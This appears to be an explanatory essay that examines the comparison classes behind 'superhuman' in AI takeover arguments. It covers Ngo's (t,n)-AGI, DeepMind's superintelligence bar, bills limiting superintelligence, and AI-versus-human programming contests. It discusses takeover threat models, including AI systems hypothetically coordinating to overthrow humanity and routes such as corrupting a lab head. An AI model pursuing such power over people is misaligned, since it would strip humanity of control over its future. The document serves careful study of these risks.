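# Superhuman relative to whom: individuals, expert teams or whole civilizations

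## Three meanings of "superhuman" in takeover arguments

A takeover argument is an argument that AI systems could gain control over humanity's future against its will. Such arguments nearly always include the claim that AI will become "superhuman", which has at least three meanings. An AI could outperform any single person, the best organized group of experts, or all of humanity working with its institutions and tools. Writers on AI risk use all three meanings, often without saying which. An AI could be superhuman in the weakest sense and still be far from able to defeat humanity, so judging a takeover argument requires knowing which sense each step depends on.

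Speakers sometimes distinguish these meanings. On January 22, 2026, in a conversation at Davos that the World Economic Forum published, Elon Musk said there might be AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He expected AI smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. Many arguments treat these two events as one, but Musk's forecast puts them roughly three to five years apart.

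### One AI, three opponents

A hypothetical chemistry AI has to find a compound with certain properties, such as a battery electrolyte that will not catch fire, and a practical way to make it. The AI beats any individual chemist, even the leading specialist in each branch. It loses to a company of 10,000 chemists, who pursue hundreds of lines of work at once, drop the ones that fail, and know how to move a reaction from a flask to a factory. It is far behind world chemistry, which includes every university and industrial laboratory, the firms that build the instruments, and the literature from which the AI learned most of its chemistry.

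Whether this AI is superhuman depends on the *comparison class*: the humans, with their numbers, time and tools, whom an AI supposedly surpasses. *Individual-level superiority* means doing better than any single human at the tasks in question, as the chemistry AI does. *Team-level superiority* means doing better than the best organized group of experts, from a handful of people to a large company. The chemistry AI might well outperform five chemists, but it does not outperform 10,000, so a claim of team-level superiority is hard to assess without knowing the team's size. *Civilization-level superiority* means doing better than all of humanity could with its institutions, accumulated knowledge and tools, including its own AI.

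Including humanity's own AI in the comparison makes "superhuman" harder to reach as the technology improves. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the standard case for existential risk from AI, points out that the relevant opponent for an advanced AI is people with state-of-the-art AI and other tools. If the world's chemists can rent last year's version of the chemistry AI, the new version has to outperform chemists using the old one.

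In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) makes a related complaint that the phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. Aguirre also warns that superintelligent systems could supplant companies, nations or a whole civilization, which is a much larger claim than supplanting individuals. Formal definitions of superintelligence differ on whether to compare AI with individuals or with these larger groups.

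The comparison also depends on how many copies of the AI are involved. A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model, and a developer can run many at once. The chemistry AI above is a single copy, and the example doesn't show how ten thousand copies would fare against the company. The philosopher Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that nobody has a clear rule for counting AI systems. A million simultaneous conversations might be a million systems or a million threads of one. Bales can leave that question open, but someone comparing AI with humans has to answer it, because "better than any chemist" may be true of one copy while "better than the chemical industry" is true, if at all, only of a great many.

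### What counts as a takeover

*Takeover*, which some writers call a power grab, means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will. Bales uses the word in nearly the same way, for AI systems that actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This meaning excludes a group of people using AI to seize power over everyone else, and a world that AI has made too complex for people to steer.

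*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a category broader than takeover, "loss of control", which covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. If governments hand one decision after another to AI systems and never get them back, that is a loss of control. It becomes a takeover only if people come to object and find they cannot reverse it.

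Writers also differ on how bad the outcome has to be. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Bales separates three milder-sounding conditions: domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization). Takeover, as used here, is closest to disenfranchisement and could in principle happen while people went on living comfortably.

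Bales also finds a shift in the meaning of "power" that resembles the shift in "superhuman". *Power to* is the capacity to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things, and so do the patients. Only gaining *power over* other people necessarily requires someone else to lose power. A simple argument holds that humans will lose power because AI will gain it, and whatever power one party gains, another loses. But the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern *power to*. The chemistry AI gains power to make electrolytes, and showing that it also gains power over chemists would take a further argument.

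The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the notion is relative to the agent's situation, so a technology that would have let an agent conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wrecked civilization and perished in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

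A decisive strategic advantage is a position in the world that depends on weapons, money and allies as well as on superior performance at tasks. An AI with civilization-level superiority only in chemistry might be no closer to gaining such an advantage.

### The common argument, step by step

Newcomers usually meet the case for takeover in something like this form:

1. Humans dominate the other animals because humans are more intelligent.
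2. AI will become more intelligent than humans.
3. So AI could dominate humans.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, records a closely related argument in six chains of reasoning from four speakers. This argument holds that AI quickly passes human-level intelligence, that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and that humans therefore cannot control, negotiate with or contest it.

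The word "humans" changes meaning during the argument. In "humans dominate the other animals" it refers to the species. In "AI will become more intelligent than humans" it usually refers to individuals, since the evidence offered is that AI outscores individual test-takers or outplays individual champions. In the conclusion it refers to the species again, now including its armies and governments. Grace objects to this shift because it makes one individual's mental capacities the bar for matching humanity's capacity to gain power, which depends a great deal on knowledge that people share and accumulate.

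If "human" means a person throughout the argument, the starting premise is false, because a lone person without tools or teaching does not dominate the other animals. The conclusion is also modest, since it shows only that an AI could get the better of a person. If "human" means the species throughout, the argument is much stronger, but its middle step now requires AI to outdo humanity as a whole. Victories over individual experts do not establish that, since the chemistry AI is better at chemistry than any living chemist and one company still beats it.

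Grace presses the point with a parody that replaces AI with corporations. Corporations do things vastly beyond the ability of any individual, pursue goals that diverge from society's, and seek power, yet hardly anyone considers them a threat to human existence. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they may not be smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. Grace answers that the original argument then has to include those features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. That seems right, and the comparison is a useful check because a large company already outperforms any individual at a wide range of tasks.

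Even if everyone agreed on what "human" meant, the argument would still depend on the assumption that greater intelligence brings dominance, which is often false. Grace observes that elephants do not rule gnats, and among people, the large differences in power do not seem to follow differences in intellect very closely.

The conclusion could still be true, but the argument for it needs another premise, and proponents have offered several. An AI might go so far beyond human ability that it could invent overpowering weapons. It might improve itself until it reached that point. Or, as Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes, AI systems no more capable than people might come to outnumber them and control more resources. Grace thinks adding a premise of this kind may work, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. These premises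 rest on different evidence, so anyone whose takeover argument relies on one should state which.

### Levels out of order and uneven abilities

For some tasks, an AI that surpasses the best individual also surpasses expert teams and civilization as a whole. Grace imagines math problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve a problem at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. Society as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either, so the first AI to solve one has surpassed all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human.

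If a chemistry problem requires a single insight that no chemist has had, 10,000 chemists may do no better than the best of them, in which case an AI that surpasses the best chemist also surpasses the whole group. But if the problem is to make and test 100,000 compounds, the result depends almost entirely on how many chemists are working, and being better than the best one helps little.

The order can also be reversed. An AI that reads every chemistry paper on the day it appears does something no company's staff could do, but it might still be worse than a good graduate student at noticing that a sample is contaminated. Some tasks don't allow superhuman performance at any level. For example, no human or machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe.

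AI abilities are also uneven across fields. Aguirre argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so AI will be far beyond humans in some and well below them in others. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment, likewise notes that AI systems may solve advanced problems yet struggle with simpler tasks. Any claim of "civilization-level superiority" therefore needs to specify which abilities it covers. A takeover would probably require several abilities together. For example, a brilliant plan for a compound is of limited use to an AI that cannot get anyone to make it.

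### Capability apart from motive

Whether an AI could take over is a separate question from whether it would try. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, separately discusses the reasons for thinking that AI might seek power, that it might obtain it, and that the result could be a catastrophe.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Dung separates the claim that AI could disempower humanity from the claim that it will try. The first premise is that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Dung then argues that someone will build it and that giving it the right goals looks like a hard technical problem. The fourth premise is that such an AI will try to disempower humanity. A critic can accept the claim about capability and reject the one about trying, or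 the reverse.

Comparing an AI with individuals, teams or civilizations addresses what it could do if it tried. Estimating the probability of takeover also requires considering its motives. Capability alone sets an upper limit on that estimate, because the probability that AI takes over cannot be higher than the probability that it is able to.

The phrase "if it tried" doesn't specify what "it" is. It could be one copy of a model, all copies of that model, or all AI systems everywhere, and each would face different opponents. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, sets motive aside by supposing that humans, for some weird reason, keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. That is a fair way to isolate the question of capability, but it puts every AI on the same side. Grace notes that the outcome depends on how much of the world's AI labor goes toward taking power rather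 than the work people wanted from it.

### How to work through a takeover argument

Someone who has to judge such an argument can take it in this order:

1. State the comparison: which humans, how many, for how long and with what tools. "Superhuman at chemistry" is too vague to check. "Beats any fifty chemists who have a year and a normal laboratory" is something one could test.
2. Look at how AI does against individual experts and against organized teams, and keep the two sets of results apart.
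3. Look at how it does against whole research fields and markets, where the opponent is everybody who has worked on the problem.
4. Ask whether running many copies could turn one person's ability into a civilization's.
5. Identify the *route*, the general way in which AI systems might gain control, and work out whom they would have to surpass to follow it. Corrupting the head of one laboratory takes far less than outproducing the world's chemical industry.
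6. Assign probabilities last, with motive included, and see how far the estimate moves when the comparison class changes.

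## How to state the comparison: which humans, how many, how long and with what tools

Most well-known definitions of superintelligence compare an AI with one person at a time, including some used in arguments about the fate of all humanity. The few that compare it with groups differ enormously in scale. One uses roughly 300,000 years of human work, and another uses eight billion years.

### Definitions that compare AI with one person

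In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with a single person, even the cleverest. Good then argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones. The definition doesn't quite support that step, because companies with thousands of employees design today's leading AI systems, and a machine that surpasses each employee individually may not surpass the whole company.

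In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. That could mean the performance of a person or of a species. Bostrom also described three forms that superintelligence might take:

- *Speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would get through about fourteen months of thinking in an hour.
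- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system of minds.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals.

Only the collective form of superintelligence is naturally compared with organizations. The other two forms start from one human mind and improve it. Someone who expects a very fast mind to outdo a laboratory still has to show that one mind thinking for a long time can replace many people working side by side.

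In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome). They exempt problems that leave no room to improve on human performance. This definition compares the AI with individual humans, but the book's title makes a claim about all of humanity. The definition alone doesn't establish that claim, so the strength of the case depends on the book's further arguments.

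Some scales grade AI more finely but still compare it with individual humans. One that is common in writing on AI alignment rates performance within a single field. A *par-human* system does about as well as most people. A *weakly superhuman* system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and a *strongly superhuman* system beats all humans by a wide margin. The highest grade is *optimal*, which means that no improvement is possible. Computers reached it in checkers in 2007. On this scale, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive field. These grades are useful for separating narrow wins from wide ones, but they don't measure how the AI would do against a thousand people who divide up the work.

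Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used percentiles to define their levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system at least as well as the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system at least as well as the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Because percentiles rank individuals, the scale stops at the best individual and can't be used to compare a system with an organization such as a pharmaceutical company.

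"Better than any human" can mean better than the best expert in each field, or better than any one person on average across fields. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective real-world plans. He meant that an AI's plans would be better than any one person's when averaged over all the businesses that hire the consulting firm McKinsey, not that the AI would beat the leading shipping expert on shipping and the leading retail expert on retail. The average standard is much easier to meet, because no human knows every industry and a language model has some knowledge of all of them. A pair of specialists might still outperform an AI that meets it.

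Other scales combine comparisons with individuals and teams. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes measurable thresholds for each stage of AI autonomy. Its "full AGI" stage requires parity with human professionals across all families of tasks, and finished work at a cost competitive with expert teams. This measures quality against individuals and only cost against teams, so an AI could meet both requirements without ever producing something that only a team can produce.

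### Adding time and numbers: Ngo's (t,n)-AGI

Ngo's post also contains the most compact way of writing down a comparison class. It starts with time. A *t-AGI* is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. Ngo gives examples for a range of times:

| Time t | Tasks at which the AI has to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognizing objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
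| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| 1 day | developing new apps, negotiating business deals |
| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising a large project |
| 1 year | basically everything |

The list stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always divide longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require anyone to hold the whole in mind. A commenter on the post disagreed because becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes much longer than a year. If an AI could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new profession, people would still have something to contribute.

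Ngo expects the first 100t-AGIs, which match experts on tasks that take 100 times as long as t, to be "*way* better than any human" at tasks that take time t. If he is right, the first AI to match experts on hundred-hour projects will be far better than anyone at one-hour tasks. This still compares the AI with individuals, not with teams or civilizations.

Ngo also specifies the number of people in the comparison. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. If the chemistry AI from the opening example can outperform any five chemists over a year but not the company of 10,000, it is a (1 year, 5)-AGI for chemistry but not a (1 year, 10,000)-AGI. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would do better on year-long tasks than everyone alive working together.

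The notation makes it easy to see how far apart two claims are. It also leaves out several things that could decide the contest.

Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, and suggests that a principled version of the framework would take into account what fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs. Ngo expects this to matter little, because an AI that can do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share of that power. That may hold for tasks the size of one person's job, but it is much less obvious for a contest with eight billion people, where the AI side might need millions of copies. The framework also sets a deadline only for the humans. In the comments under the post, Ngo defends this as the point of the framework, which is to compare what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. But the AI's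 time matters a great deal for takeover, because people would have forty years to notice a plan that took an AI forty years to carry out.

Ngo doesn't specify which tools the n humans have, such as a laboratory, an internet connection or last year's best AI, and their tools can matter more than n. Grace compares a stone-age genius, who might spend a day fetching water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from other continents.

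The comparison also depends on how well the humans coordinate. If they work together only as well as real crowds do, adding people could make the group worse and easier for the AI to beat. If they coordinate perfectly, (1 year, 8 billion) describes a hypothetical group, because eight billion people have never worked together on anything.

*What the humans already know.* Commenters in the same discussion pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions that took decades to build, so "one second of work" leaves out his years of preparation. Ngo replied that picking questions one expert has already studied is unfair to the AI. A fair comparison probably has to start both sides on a problem that is new to them.

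The time a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. One commenter noted that summarizing a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might each take a person a month, but expected AI to manage the summary long before the invention. Ngo agreed that AI won't become able to do all tasks of equal length at once, though he expects those advances to come closer together than one would otherwise guess. A (t,n) claim therefore needs to list the tasks it covers.

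### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), has since specified most of these details. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, as one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The definition of ASI excludes systems that are superhuman in a single field, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

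They require an ASI to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of expert-level people. The groups are well coordinated, spend ten years on a single problem, and have the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as its textbooks and education. The AI should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", finishing within about a year what takes the experts ten.

Genewein and colleagues also address the coordination problem. They define the group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". Under this rule, extra people can never lower the group's performance, because the group can leave out anyone it doesn't need. The AI has to beat the most brilliant person on a problem that needs one brilliant insight,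 and a group of 30,000 on a problem that needs that many workers.

On the AI side, a single ASI may be a collective of millions of instances running in parallel. This avoids arguments about whether a million copies are one system or many, but it also leaves the AI's compute unlimited. A system could qualify with a modest number of copies or with most of the world's chips. The researchers conservatively estimate that *effective compute*, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so the difference between these cases could shrink quickly.

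DeepMind's thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. Ngo's eight billion people working for one year put in eight billion, more than 25,000 times as much. But the DeepMind bar is harder in some ways, because its humans are all experts, while most of Ngo's eight billion know nothing about any given technical problem. The experts also have ten years rather than one, which matters a lot when each experiment has to wait for the one before it.

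Genewein and colleagues compare the size of their group to that of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. Outperforming such a group at almost every task is the top of the range for team-level superiority, and anyone who believed that an AI had done it would have good reason to be alarmed. Civilization-level superiority is even harder to reach, because an AI that passed the DeepMind test could still lose a conflict with governments, armies and several billion people equipped with the technology of the day.

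### Why the tools have a date

Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 technology, though nobody will ever fight an AI with it, because a threshold defined by human performance keeps rising as tools and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could reach ASI level on any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task, so no AI could ever count as superhuman. The researchers judge that experts with 2010 technology could not build an ASI first. The historical record is consistent with this, since the whole AI field started from 2010 technology, got better chips along the way, and had reached only the language model GPT-3 by 2020.

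Grace draws a different lesson from this changing baseline. An AI agent that made art on its own initiative would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tool versions of each new AI ability, AI agents may never gain an overwhelming lead on the tasks that matter. Grace claims that a smaller gap would make loss of control slower and easier to prevent, not that people would stay ahead.

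The size of the gap would depend on what advantages an agent has over a person with a good tool. Grace names three possible ones. First, there may be no equivalent tool, if training a system to have the ability always produces an agent. Second, an agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, while a tool does its own part without information about what that part is for. Third, using a mental ability is smoother than using a device. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it in the supermarket, where other people don't bother to take out a calculator. For a large one-off decision such as buying a house, everyone uses a calculator, so the advantage disappears. Grace concludes that the gap could be small for large, important tasks, but suggests that agents would keep an edge in fast-changing strategic situations. A takeover attempt could easily be one of those, which makes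 the argument less reassuring.

Both ways of handling tools are sound, for different purposes. Fixing the humans' tools at a given date is useful for tracking progress, because scores from 2026 and 2030 then refer to the same opponent. For assessing takeover, the relevant tools are the ones people will have when an AI makes its attempt. Showing that an AI is superior to experts with 2010 technology doesn't establish that it could defeat the world of 2030, because the comparison leaves out twenty years of human progress, including the AI that other people will have.

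Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that doesn't depend on a date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, an AI would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of humans. Chess programs met this test around 2016, when human-computer teams began losing to computers playing alone. The test is close to *epistemic efficiency*, the condition in which no person or group can find a predictable error in an AI's estimates. The obsolescence test is harder to meet than the 2010 version, possibly much harder if AI tools keep amplifying people's abilities for a long time. The researchers still prefer the 2010 version, partly because "obsolescence" wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed. Even an ASI that needs no help with its thinking would need people to direct it toward results that people find worthwhile.

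The obsolescence test has another weakness for judging takeover arguments, because it puts the humans and the AI on the same side. If people add nothing to the best AI, they could not improve its plans, but they would not necessarily lose to it, since they might have a second copy of the same AI working for them.

### What vagueness costs in policy

Lawmakers and companies have begun to write limits on superintelligence, and an unstated comparison class in those limits can decide what is legal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the published summary of a US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, gives two tests for superintelligence, and meeting either is enough. An AI system meets the first if it shows, or people could easily modify it to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. It meets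 the second if it could devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill's cognitive test doesn't specify which humans a system is compared with. If it means the median person, then what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, a system only as capable as that person, already counts as superintelligent under the bill. If it means the best specialist in each field, far fewer systems qualify. "Match" is also a lower bar than "exceed", and "a broad range" is a lower bar than "virtually all". Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so a prosecutor and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether the ban covers a model on sale today. People who violate it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls "the corporate death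 penalty".

The disempowerment test pits a system against a much stronger opponent, all of humanity, but the result also depends on how well humanity can defend itself. Better cyberdefense could make a system that once passed the test fail it, even if the system hadn't changed. Undermining one government also takes far less capability than disempowering the species, and people have undermined many governments without superhuman help.

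An AI with extraordinary skill at hacking and little else might be dangerous without matching people across a broad range of tasks, and writers dispute whether a takeover requires superintelligence at all. The "or" is useful because a law that required both conditions would not cover such a system. But it also means that the bill uses one word for a machine as clever as an ordinary person and a machine that could defeat the world, so someone could support a ban on the latter without knowing that it covers the former.

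OpenAI's proposal has a different difficulty, because the human abilities it measures AI against can change. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, commented that the plan is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a plan that requires evidence of safeguards at each step, but the complaint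 has some force. If "human abilities" include what people can do with AI, each new product raises them and could justify a looser limit on the next one.

For a measure the company suggests *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

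$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options, and a lower score is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text, so progress should be tracked by how well models predict. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, even though this helps competitors.

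The formula for perplexity doesn't refer to people, so a perplexity-based limit on how far AI may exceed human ability needs some way of converting a score into a statement about individuals, teams or civilizations. So far nobody has one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), relays Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little, though the models were released almost three years apart. Thezvi notes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A cap on perplexity would have missed almost all of that progress.

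Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of the problem using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not hold, especially once a cap gives labs a reason to put all their effort into the parts it doesn't cover.

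On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve for *pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and a useful way to forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training, but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, so a cap on loss would not limit the gains from that stage. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how much capability an AI needs to beat a company or a country. Finding that out requires contests with companies and countries, or good substitutes for them.

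### A checklist, filled in for two claims

Six questions cover most of what these definitions leave out. The table applies them to two claims that AI will be superhuman. The first is the kind of sentence that appears in many takeover arguments: "AI will be superhuman, better than any person at almost every mental task." The second uses "superhuman" in the sense of Genewein and colleagues.

| Question | "Better than any person" | The Google DeepMind bar |
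|---|---|---|
| People: who are they, and how many? | One at a time, presumably including the best | Tens of thousands of experts |
| Time: how long does each side get? | Not stated | Ten years for the people, about one year or less for the AI |
| Tools: what may the people use? | Not stated | The technology and cultural artifacts of 2010 |
| Coordination: how well do the people work together? | They don't | As well as a large group hypothetically could |
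| AI compute: how many copies, running for how long? | Not stated | Possibly millions of copies, with no limit on compute |
| Breadth: which tasks, and does the AI have to win each one? | Almost every mental task, possibly only on average | Virtually all tasks and domains |

The first claim could be true for years before the second becomes true. Someone who accepts the second should expect the AI to beat a large company, but still has to ask about present-day tools, the rest of humanity, and whether the AI could get enough copies to win.

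When an author leaves a row blank, it is safest to fill it in from the author's evidence. If one model outscored individual specialists who each had an afternoon and no AI assistance, that supports a claim about one specialist working for one afternoon without AI tools, on the kinds of question in the test. If the argument later depends on the AI outdoing a country's intelligence services over several years, the author needs evidence for that too.

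## Testing AI against individual experts and organized teams

Most of the evidence that AI is superhuman at anything comes from contests with people. By 2026, AI had beaten the world's best individual programmers at difficult programming puzzles. There is less evidence about teams, and it comes mainly from comparisons with groups of three university students and from hacking contests, where it is often unclear how much people helped the AI.

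### What makes a contest fair

The AI and its human opponents should get the same tasks, the same deadline and the same limit on how many answers they can submit. The tasks have to be new, because a language model's training data may include solutions to old ones. Equal tools are harder to arrange. Organizers can ban the internet for everyone, but the AI still runs in a data center while each human contestant has one computer. The practical remedy is to publish how much computing the AI used. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the company's agent finished ahead of 804 human entrants using $1,300 of compute, roughly what a skilled programmer earns in a few days.

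Beating the average entrant shows little if half the field are beginners. An AI attempting a takeover would face the strongest defenders available, so the relevant result is the one against the best person or team. The number of entries also matters, because a developer who enters twelve versions of an agent and reports the best score is more likely to benefit from luck than one who enters a single version.

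Organizers should also report results for AI working alone separately from results for people using AI, because those people count as part of humanity's side. If a security expert with an AI assistant beats one without, humanity's defenses have improved, but the result doesn't show whether AI could get past them.

### Why a team is harder to beat than its members

Suppose three people each solve a problem with probability 0.3, independently of one another. The team fails only if all three fail. For a team of $n$ people who each succeed with probability $p$,

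$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^n,$$

which for this team is $1-0.7^3 \approx 0.66$. An AI that solved half of such problems would outperform every member and still lose to the team. A team of ten such people would succeed 97% of the time.

Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to explain why groups in an earlier experiment had solved more puzzles than people working alone. A group needed only one member who could solve the puzzle, so groups could do better even if working together didn't improve their reasoning.

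The calculation assumes that the members fail for different reasons, not because they all lack the same insight. It also assumes that the team recognizes a correct answer when one member finds it. This is easy with a riddle, but with a business plan the member who has the right answer may fail to persuade the others.

Real groups sometimes do better than the formula predicts. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked students to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for by proposing equations and learning the answers. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working separately. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

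Groups can fall well short of what their members' combined ideas and knowledge would allow. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, 1987) found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, largely because only one person can speak at a time. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Garold Stasser and William Titus, 1985) found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. The groups often picked the wrong candidate for a post even though their members collectively had the facts that pointed to the right one.

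Whether a group outperforms its best member seems to depend on the task. In *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues had 1,200 people solve puzzles of varying complexity. On complex puzzles, but not on simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. If that pattern holds for larger groups and longer projects, a contest built from simple tasks will understate how much stronger a team is than its members.

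A large group is not necessarily a strong opponent. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, and won. His win doesn't show that he was stronger than a well-run organization of 50,000 chess players with a year to prepare. The same caution applies when an AI beats a large group, because the group may not have been organized at all.

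### Contests against individuals

The hardest recent test against individuals was the 2026 World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming site. The event had two divisions, each with 12 human finalists. OpenAI sponsored it and entered a system in both divisions.

In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem that nobody is expected to solve perfectly. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) gave them two days to work on one problem, required at least five minutes between submissions and allowed none overnight. A year earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model that led for most of a ten-hour final. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers of the 2026 final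 picked a problem meant to favor humans, but the AI won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

The seven-hour algorithm division of the AtCoder contest asked for exact solutions to mathematically hard problems. The OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that two of the problems held the system up for hours, and that it solved one of them only after about three hours. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The system had no internet access and used a small program to scale up its computing during the contest, but the article does not report how much computing it used.

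The point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) can be used to partly answer whether the humans would have done better as a team. Problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C 1,500, and D and E 2,500 each. The runner-up's score of 4,300 is only possible by solving A, B and either D or E. No human solved C or E, so the runner-up must have solved D, and therefore every problem that any human solved. Pooling the correct solutions of all 12 finalists would have given the same 4,300 points, a little over half the AI's score.

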